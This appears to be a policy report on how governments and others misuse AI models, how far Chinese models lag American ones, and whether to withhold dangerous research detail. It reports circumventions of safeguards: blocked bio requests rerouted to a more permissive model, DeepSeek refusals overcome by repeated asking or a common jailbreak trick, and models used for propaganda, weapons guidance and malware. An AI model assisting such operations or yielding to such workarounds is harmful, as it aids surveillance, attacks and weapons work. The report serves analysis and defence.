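| About 70 false news sites for various countries | A French advertising company | Two |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia | A Turkish technology company | Two |
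| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | People linked to an exiled opposition group | Two |
| Political posts in Kenya | One person, probably local | One |

The radio operation spread furthest because it had its own station. According to the research project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and paid for the station in 2017. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that looked like the work of local journalists. Claude also wrote staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and helped score employees' articles to decide whom to dismiss. Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the operator attributed the accusations to anonymous sources.

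The Iranian operators used Claude more for planning, producing manuals, fake personas, lists of targets and rules for timing posts. One group turned public reports by Iran's security services into posts that showed no link to the services, and paid to promote its material on more than 100 Iranian channels. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the operators attributed false claims to Western research institutes, including RAND. They hid their location but repeatedly told Claude where they worked, which helped Anthropic identify them.

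Anthropic did not categorize a ninth case, which involved staff and contractors of Russian state media. Some of their text reached live broadcasts, while one post that investigators could match had about 2,000 views. In most of the nine cases, the content attracted few real readers. The scale measures spread across platforms better than persuasion, so one man in rural Bangladesh was placed in the same category as three Iranian state bodies.

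Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user also asked it to edit status reports on other secret operations, and from those reports OpenAI inferred a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. In August, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned accounts in Russia that promoted the "International Burke Institute", which called itself an expert community based in Israel.

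People have used Gemini to make propaganda, but Google Threat Intelligence Group had not found any of it in circulation and saw no breakthrough from it. AI makes content easier to produce, but it still has to reach an audience, and states have an advantage there because they own broadcasters.

### Weapons and biological research

Anthropic describes six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Chinese cases included software for choosing which air defences to attack first, which had a scenario with twelve targets in Taiwan. Its developer appeared to have links to Chinese military research institutions.

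The Yemeni group came closest to a physical result. Its members used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team to write guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired one. The test apparently failed, and within hours they asked Claude why. Anthropic doesn't say who they worked for. They were in northern Yemen, which the Houthi movement largely controls, and if they belonged to it, they would be hard to classify as state or non-state actors.

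The five biological cases all involved working scientists, several of them with state support, whereas most safety policies and trials focus on novices. One grant application proposed making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, better at spreading and evading immunity. It listed civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the researchers' requests, and the platform they used to reach Claude began sending such questions to a more permissive model.

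In another case, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters limited the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which provided mostly clerical help. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and the same research could contribute to vaccines. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

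None of these cases involves a bioterrorist, but that is only weak evidence that no bioterrorist has tried. Anthropic was looking at state institutions in that search, and its filters are designed to stop novices from getting help with known weapons. The cases do show that scientists with laboratories and official funding will go to some trouble to use American models.

### Open weights and the Chinese military

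Anthropic banned the Malian consultant, but the platform kept working because it ran on local models, presumably open-weight ones, inside the intelligence service. Anthropic could see the project only because the consultant had used Claude to write the software, and it might not have detected a similar project built by a government's own programmers.

The first widely reported military use of open weights involved Meta's Llama. In November 2024 Reuters described a paper by Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. They had used about 100,000 military dialogues to adapt a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, which they called ChatBIT, to answer questions and help process intelligence. They wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they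 measured performance.

The paper is good evidence that military researchers could take an American model and ignore its licence. It does little to show a military advantage, because the training data were modest and Reuters found no confirmation that the army used ChatBIT. Meta replied that one outdated American model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI.

By 2025 Chinese military buyers had a strong domestic alternative in DeepSeek. That October, Reuters reported seeing a dozen tenders from military units that mentioned DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners.

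A tender shows what a buyer wants, but doesn't establish that a supplier delivered it or that soldiers found it useful. The 48-second figure measures speed, but the quality of the plans would matter more in a war. These purchases are also hard to treat as misuse of an open release, because the Chinese army was buying Chinese technology and could presumably have obtained the models even if DeepSeek had never published them.

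Malware gives firmer evidence because investigators can analyze its code. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described a program that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. The team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. The program used Qwen2.5-Coder to generate Windows commands for gathering information about the computer and copying documents. Google Threat Intelligence Group included it in a November 2025 report on malware that calls AI models while it runs. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* also connects APT28 and Qwen with that report.

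A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, so the attackers gained little new ability. They may have gained some stealth, because a security scanner cannot find commands that are not yet in the file. The program also reached Qwen through Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-weight models and could in principle have noticed and blocked the requests. Attackers avoid such monitoring completely only when they run an open-weight model on hardware they control.

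Anthropic identified some users of Chinese models by accident, when it discovered that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers for training. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, was analysing camera footage from Chengdu to judge whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Others were building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau, and another was handling data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence. These requests suggest that reports by US companies miss a good deal of state use, but they don't show what governments do with downloaded weights, because the customers were using hosted Chinese services.

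### Why the record is lopsided

The misuse that companies find depends partly on where they look. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, Russia or Iran, so a user there breaks its rules just by logging in and may have to prove their identity. Security teams also have long lists of addresses, tools and habits used by known state groups, and much less information about a new criminal. A government that uses a model under contract would appear in a misuse report only if the company decided it had broken the rules, so the near-absence of American agencies from these reports is weak evidence of how they use AI.

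If a company detects some kinds of groups more easily than others, its report can give the wrong impression of which kind misuses its model most. Suppose 20 state groups and 400 criminal groups misuse a model, and the company detects half of the state groups but 1 per cent of the criminal ones. It would find ten state groups and four criminal groups. A reader of its report might conclude that states were the main problem, although there were 20 times as many criminal groups.

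Deciding who is a state actor is also difficult. Anthropic calls the Changsha operation espionage, and the group collected material that matched Chinese intelligence priorities. But two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for jobs at a security company. They did their hands-on hacking only against victims in China. They could have been working for the state, practising for a career, or both. Sophistication was traditionally one clue to state involvement, but Anthropic warns that a sophisticated attack no longer reliably indicates a sophisticated attacker. The operators it identifies most confidently are often those who carelessly named their employer.

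The reports also lack the totals needed to turn cases into rates. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. That figure covers only accounts Anthropic caught, and there is no way to tell what share of all hackers they represent. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all threat actors now probably use AI in some way. If so, we learn almost nothing about the danger from finding that a group uses it.

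Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. AI companies often see propaganda before it is published, and people investigating a break-in may see the damage without knowing which model the attackers used. Mishcon de Reya notes that more skilled attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid monitoring. If so, the record of hosted misuse would overrepresent people who were less careful or who needed the strongest available model.

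### What the records can rank

Some comparisons between state and non-state actors are reasonable within a single kind of harm. Governments and their contractors are responsible for the gravest recorded surveillance, because they have the legal powers, databases and police to act on what they find. State propagandists have reached the widest audiences, mainly through broadcasters they already controlled. In documented cyberattacks, non-state attackers have stolen at least as many records as state spies, though the secrets they took were not necessarily as important.

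China appears in more kinds of recorded misuse than any other country, from spying on dissidents to weapons software. This supports treating the Chinese government as a serious concern, but it doesn't establish that China misuses AI more than Russia or Iran does, because China has more people and AI companies and gets more attention from American investigators.

The records cannot show which actors misuse AI most often or cause the most total harm. They are also a poor measure of uplift, because Anthropic tries to estimate how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation but has no comparison group. Nor can they show whether open-weight models cause more harm than hosted ones, since companies that monitor their users report the hosted cases, while open-weight cases are recorded only if they happen to become public.

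Companies could fill some of these gaps without revealing how they catch people. They could publish how many accounts they investigated and banned for each type of actor, and how confident they were in each classification. Random checks of ordinary accounts would help even more, because they would find attackers nobody was looking for.

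## How quickly China matches American AI capabilities

How much a foreign government gains from an American model depends on what its own developers can already do. Estimates published in 2026 of how far China is behind range from a "couple of weeks" (Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*) to as much as nine months (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). They differ so much because researchers test different skills and calculate the lag in different ways.

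### How researchers measure the lag

Capability lag is the time it takes one country's AI developers to match a level of ability that another's have reached. Most estimates rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. To calculate the lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and counts how long ago the leading American model last scored the same or lower.

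From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models lagged behind the best American models by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. Every model at the frontier in those years came from the United States. This measure of the lag grows each day until a better Chinese model appears, so an estimate made just after a major Chinese release will usually be below the average.

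Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed model between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times from resampled results. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations. If Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

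The estimated lag also depends on the date from which it is counted. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index. That is above OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old and scores 150.0, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old and scores 153.5. K2.6 is eight months behind if the lag is counted from the release of GPT-5, the model closest to it in score, or five months behind if it is counted from when an American model surpassed K2.6's level.

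Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. Leading American companies also don't always release their best models, and the index cannot include models that no one outside the company has tested.

### Four answers for one model

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters.

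| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The company's comparison with the best models | 3 to 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Attack on a simulated company network | More than 7 |
| CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | A range of benchmarks | About 8 |

The first estimate comes from DeepSeek's technical paper, quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, and the last comes from CAISI. Both could have an interest in the answer, since DeepSeek wants customers and CAISI belongs to a rival government. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's results showed a widening gap while the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis found a fairly constant one. But an eight-month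 lag is close to Epoch's long-run average.

The British figures come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones that need more than ten years' experience. It also tested them in a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

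Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model in these tests. It matched American models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but in the simulated network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

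The longer lag in the network could mean that open models are worse at keeping a plan going over many steps, or just that they lacked the skill for one particular step. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thinks it fits a wider pattern in which open-weight models look strong on the surface but generalise less well. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it used far fewer networks than short tasks. It also warns that the models GLM-5.2 had caught up with came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had recorded.

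News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead, and these figures are the hardest to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7 per cent behind the best American one in April 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence described a 6 per cent gap in June as a record low. In October, the state-owned China Daily announced another record low, of about 3 per cent, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

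The percentage gap between two test scores doesn't measure how long the weaker side needs to catch up. Suppose the best American score on a test rises from 1,400 to 1,440 in six months. A Chinese model that scores 1,400 at the end of that period is six months behind, even though its score is less than 3 per cent lower.

By December, the gap had grown on at least one index. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that on 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten of Artificial Analysis's ranking. The best Chinese model, MiniMax's M4, scored 47, which was 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points.

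Part of that change comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks in which the model works as an agent. Chinese models do worse on both. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

### What Kimi K3 showed

The low estimates mostly date from July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model to date. Within a day it became the first Chinese model to lead a well-known ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that America's commanding lead was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China, wrote that K3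 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap.

K3's other results were much less even. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 scored about 39 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models scored close to 90 per cent. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, with a best guess of six, and expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

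The gap was especially clear in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests from the British and American testers' joint examination of K3 shortly after its release. In the first, models received 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and had to turn them into working attacks. The second used the 32-step simulated network.

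| Result | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

K3 was still the strongest open-weight model the two institutes had compared. GLM-5.2, the previous leader, reached step 11 on average in the network and scored 24 per cent on the browser test, where K3 scored 32 per cent. K3's one complete attack indicates that it can compromise a small, badly defended company network by itself once someone has given it a way in. Real networks may be harder, because the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers call the results preliminary, and their overall cyber score for K3 is based only on the browser test.

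K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. UK AISI had similar results with the earlier Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers got past this by asking a few more times. An evaluation by CAISI, part of NIST (2025), found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

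The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, but ordinary customers cannot switch them off. A criminal may therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. A capable government gains less from K3's missing safeguards because its engineers could remove safeguards from any open-weight model.

### Who gains from each country's releases

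A government with strong domestic developers gains from a foreign open-weight model only if that model can do something domestic models cannot. Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen3 model eleven days before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On Epoch's index, the Chinese model scores 145.8 and the American one 140.8. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but there is no sign that OpenAI's release gave the Chinese government any general ability it lacked.

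Governments and criminal groups without their own AI developers could already download Qwen3, so the American release added little for them either. As long as the best open-weight models are Chinese, American companies cannot keep that level of capability from terrorists, criminals or smaller states by withholding their own weights.

K3's size limits who can use it privately. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *27th July 2026*), far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Most states can afford that, unlike most lone attackers, who could instead pay a company to run the model but would risk being noticed.

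Using a hosted copy can be very cheap. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.6, and so may not need the stronger model.

The argument that China does not depend on American releases applies only to models American companies publish. If Anthropic released the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, Chinese engineers would get a model far ahead of anything their own companies had announced. The K3 results suggest that a model with strong hacking skills would be particularly valuable to them, since Chinese developers were far behind in that area.

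### What China still gets from abroad

Chinese developers also rely on American developers more than their models' scores suggest. Anthropic, like the American agencies, has accused Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distilling American models, Axios reports. Mowshowitz judged K3 to be "somewhat distilled". If so, its scores partly reflect American work, and Moonshot might have needed longer to reach the same level alone. Copying another model's answers can help a company follow quickly but is a poor way to take the lead, because someone else has to build the better model first.

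Distillation might also explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at coding, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. American companies restrict what their hosted models say about attacks, so a developer copying those models' answers would see few good examples of hacking. If this explanation is right, safeguards on hosted models make hacking skills harder to copy, as well as protecting against direct misuse.

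Chinese developers also depend on American chips. Axios reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through extensive smuggling networks. They still have far fewer than their rivals. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American developer has more than 36 times DeepSeek's computing power. According to Egypt Independent, Z.AI founder Tang Jie told a meeting in Beijing that the gap between Chinese and American models "may be widening", and experts there blamed limited access to chips and capital.

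Published methods have helped China the longest. Webster points out that the Chinese government issued its national AI plan in 2017, days after Google researchers published the paper that led to today's language models. Every major developer, American or Chinese, has since built on that work. Theft may also have helped, as the charges against a former Google employee suggest, but no public measurement isolates its contribution.

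These gains are good evidence that China benefits from American AI, but they provide little evidence about the effect of open-weight releases. An American company that stopped publishing weights would not prevent distillation, which works on hosted models, or chip smuggling or the theft of company secrets. The clearest case of dependence on open weights is Chinese military researchers' use of Meta's Llama in 2024, and a year later military buyers were asking for DeepSeek.

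The widening gap at the end of 2026 could mean that China is struggling without American help, or that American companies have sped up. Huxiu describes the ban on chip sales and new barriers to distillation as headwinds for Chinese developers, but it also reports that Claude now leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1 per cent. Trouble at one Chinese company would not show that the whole country is struggling because, as *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) argues, China has dozens of strong developers while the United States has three at the frontier.

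### The debate in China over open weights

The day after K3's release, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The second of his four views on AI development was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Some observers nonetheless concluded that China had committed itself to open-weight models whatever the risk.

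Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, reads the speech as a sign that the government hasn't decided how to balance the two aims. Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014, and China's rules for generative AI require the state to give the two equal weight. The phrase "open source and openness" had already appeared in the 2017 plan, where it referred to sharing technology in general.

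The government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk. Officials can also see benefits in open models, which put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors and engineers to start-ups, and undercut expensive American competitors. Publishing weights also suits companies that lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, likewise presents openness as a strategy that strengthens Chinese industry.

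Webster doubts that Beijing will restrict open weights once dissidents can use them against the Communist Party, though foreign observers often expect it to. Anyone trying to reach a large audience in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor what people write, and Chinese developers train some political restrictions into the weights. An uprising large enough to overcome these controls would threaten the government with or without AI.

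Webster thinks a cyber threat to China is a more plausible trigger. A Chinese model as good as Mythos could help criminals or hostile states attack Chinese systems, and a disaster traced to it would damage China's reputation. But China already considers itself very vulnerable to American spying and sabotage, and the US government has Mythos-level tools. A new open model would be decisive only for attackers who have the skill, computing power and motive to attack China but lack a good enough model, and it isn't clear that there are many of them.

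A demonstration that a model could help create a biological or chemical weapon might also alarm officials. They could then require developers to remove dangerous material from training data or train models to refuse dangerous requests, without banning the publication of weights.

Being behind also gives Beijing some reassurance. Chinese experts told Webster that if advanced models turn out to be dangerous in unexpected ways, Americans will probably find out first, which would leave Chinese officials time to block a similar release. That reasoning depends on a lag of several months. If Chinese developers were only weeks behind, officials would have little time to learn from an American accident.

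Companies may withhold their weights before the government asks them to. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 on its own servers, probably because it earns money from cloud computing, but resumed publishing weights for its top models with Qwen 3.8. If other developers follow MiniMax, which withheld M4's weights in December, the Chinese government could have access to capabilities that foreign users cannot download.

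## The argument for withholding detail from rival states

If Chinese developers usually need several months to match American ones, an American company that finds a dangerous capability might hope to lengthen the delay by saying less about it. The argument for doing so has four premises:

- Published detail would help a rival get the capability sooner.
- The rival would use the capability to cause harm.
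- Defenders need the detail less than the rival does, or can get it privately.
- The secret will last long enough for the delay to matter.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. For example, withholding detail does not hinder a rival that already has the capability, and a week of secrecy is little use to defenders who need a year to prepare. The record of misuse by several governments, including China's, supports the premise about harm, though mostly for spying and surveillance. Whether the other premises hold depends on exactly what the company would publish.

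### Four kinds of detail

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form of the information. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable developer could work out in detail, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public, which can show an adversary which of countless ways of doing harm are the most promising.

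An AI company can reveal four kinds of detail about a dangerous capability. The table illustrates them with a model that finds flaws in widely used software.

| Detail | What a rival learns | What defenders learn |
|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists | The search is worth making | They should prepare |
| How strong it is, such as the number of flaws found and the cost of each | How much to invest | How urgently to act |
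| How the company obtained it | How to build a similar model | How to build one for defence |
| How to use it, such as a working attack on one flaw | How to attack now | What to repair and how to test the repair |

Just knowing that a capability exists can help a rival by narrowing its search. Suppose a state has ten ideas for attacking a system, only one of which works, and needs two months to test each. If it tests them one at a time, it will find the right one after 11 months on average. If an announcement narrows the list to two, the average falls to three months. The state also learns that the search can succeed, so it is less likely to give up after a few failures. Bostrom makes the same point about the nuclear bomb, arguing that demonstrating it was possible made others more likely to try to build one and to succeed.

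A state with enough staff to test all ten ideas at once would need two months with or without the announcement. The announcement would save it money but no time, unless it had not been looking at all. An announcement is therefore most useful to a rival when the discovery is surprising. By late 2026 every large government knew that AI can find software flaws, but some might not have thought to look in a particular place.

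Bostrom also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A company that announces a discovery as too dangerous to describe runs the same risk. It could avoid that risk by saying nothing, but then the public would not know to prepare.

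### Who can use what a company publishes

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask two main questions about attackers: whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another, and whether they could apply it if they read it in a publication. Publication helps attackers most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, where they are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves.

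Different kinds of published detail help different actors. An original scientific insight mainly helps strong actors who could not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps weaker ones, since a strong team could write its own after reading the paper. Model weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. Even someone with very little expertise may be able to exploit a software flaw with a ready-made attack program.

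This suggests that a company should guard its unusual insights most closely if it is worried about a leading state, and its tools and weights if it is worried about amateurs. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that states may employ researchers who could make some discoveries on their own. They reply that many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power, so a decision about publication should consider all wrongdoers, not just the most capable. That is a good reason to withhold some research, but it makes rival states less important to the argument for withholding it.

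Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same finding. They want researchers to ask what rule they would like the whole field to follow. This is sensible advice for a field that can agree on a rule, but a company estimating how long its secret will last still has to allow for foreign laboratories that have not agreed to one.

### Keeping a lead

A company might withhold its methods to preserve its lead, even if it did not expect a rival to misuse them. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom worries that if everybody has the same algorithms, several developers will approach extremely powerful AI at nearly the same time. He imagines a leading developer that needs six more months to make its system safe. It could take that time if it were a year ahead, but if it were only a month ahead, it would be overtaken, perhaps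 by a less careful competitor.

The argument for withholding detail from rival states is an argument for secrecy about science and code. Bostrom thinks developers should share safety techniques. He has mixed views about openness on capabilities because it helps society prepare but might intensify the race. He notes that secrecy makes it more likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. Anyone who fears misuse by the leading company or its government should count that against secrecy.

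Whoever is ahead may not be able to keep a large lead anyway. In his earlier paper, Bostrom suggested that information might leak faster as the technological gap grows, and that a country might be able to keep secret only about one generation of weapons beyond what its enemy has. Faster research would then push both sides towards more destructive weapons without widening the gap. If AI works the same way, a company that stops publishing but keeps advancing quickly will still supply its rivals with its research through spies and departing employees.

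### What defenders need to know

For ordinary software flaws, Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosure often helps defenders more than attackers, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a fix. Programmers can often write one within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding such flaws themselves, since this is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

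Other weaknesses are much harder to repair. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Technical detail about nuclear weapons hardly helps defenders, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge is of no use in designing a bunker.

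Shevlane and Dafoe compare much AI misuse to flaws in physical locks, which are hard to fix. Criminals have used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone, for example, and society cannot easily stop people from trusting familiar voices. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories.

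A model that finds software flaws belongs in both groups. Its maker can report each flaw to the company responsible for the software, which can then fix it. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives defenders the detail they need without making it public. No comparable fix exists for the method used to build such a model, so publishing the method would help defenders less. Private disclosure also becomes difficult when thousands of organisations have to act, because informing them all is almost the same as informing the public.

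Security specialists have long distrusted "security by obscurity", which means relying on attackers not to know how a system works. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy obtained its design. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), which applies this experience to AI, grants that hiding a design can make an attack harder. Depending on secrecy is dangerous, however, because an attacker may find an unpublished flaw while the system's owners feel safe. This is a strong objection to permanent silence, but a much weaker one to a few months of silence while somebody repairs the flaw.

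Defenders may also need detail before they believe that a problem is real. The same paper describes how organisations used to publish supposedly anonymous records, including people's Netflix histories. Critics doubted that such records were safe, but organisations took the risk more seriously only after researchers showed that people in them could be identified. A vague warning about a secret weakness could be as easy to ignore as the critics' doubts, particularly if the repair is expensive.

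Some experimental evidence favours secrecy. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied attacks that alter a picture slightly so that an AI model mislabels it. The attacker cannot see the target model and so practises on a substitute. In tests of nine attacks on 181 models, attackers generally did better when both the substitute and the target had been trained to resist such attacks, or when neither had.

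Fenaux and colleagues then compared two games. In one, attacker and defender choose their models without knowing the other's choice. In the other, the defender first reveals whether its model has this protection. For one attack on a standard set of photographs, a defender that kept its choice secret did best by using an unprotected model about 22 per cent of the time, so that the attacker could not predict which model it would face. The defender's model then mislabelled 36.07 per cent of the altered pictures, compared with 36.41 per cent when the defender revealed its choice. Across 18 combinations of attack and picture set, revealing the choice left the defender worse off in 11, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points.

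These losses are small, though the defender revealed only one fact. The game also could not have shown a benefit from openness, because a defender that revealed its choice had to commit to one option and no outsiders could use the information to make the model safer. The result supports keeping quiet about one's own defences, but it has little bearing on whether to tell other people about a weakness in theirs.

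### How long the GPT-2 secret lasted

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, but published only a small version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

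Others had replicated GPT-2 before then. By 20 August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Two days later, Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published the weights of their own copy. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, reports that the two had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another laboratory, and estimated that the training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Their copy performed about as well as the original on most of the texts they tested.

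OpenAI's precaution kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months, although the company waited nine to release its own. The delay might have been shorter if others had not cooperated. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, replicated the model and planned to publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. The AI company Hugging Face and the developers of Grover also held back their larger models for a time.

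OpenAI had withheld only part of what it knew. It had announced the capability, shown how strong it was and described how the model worked, so others needed mainly money and effort to replicate it. Complete silence might have delayed them longer. OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), defends staged release on other grounds, as a way to gain time to study risks and benefits before publishing each larger version.

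It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The precaution may have worked, but by then the second-largest version and the students' copy had been public for more than two months, which suggests GPT-2 was not very useful to wrongdoers. In its report, OpenAI traced online discussion of misuse to media attention, as one would expect from an attention hazard. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, who led the institute that helped develop Grover, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

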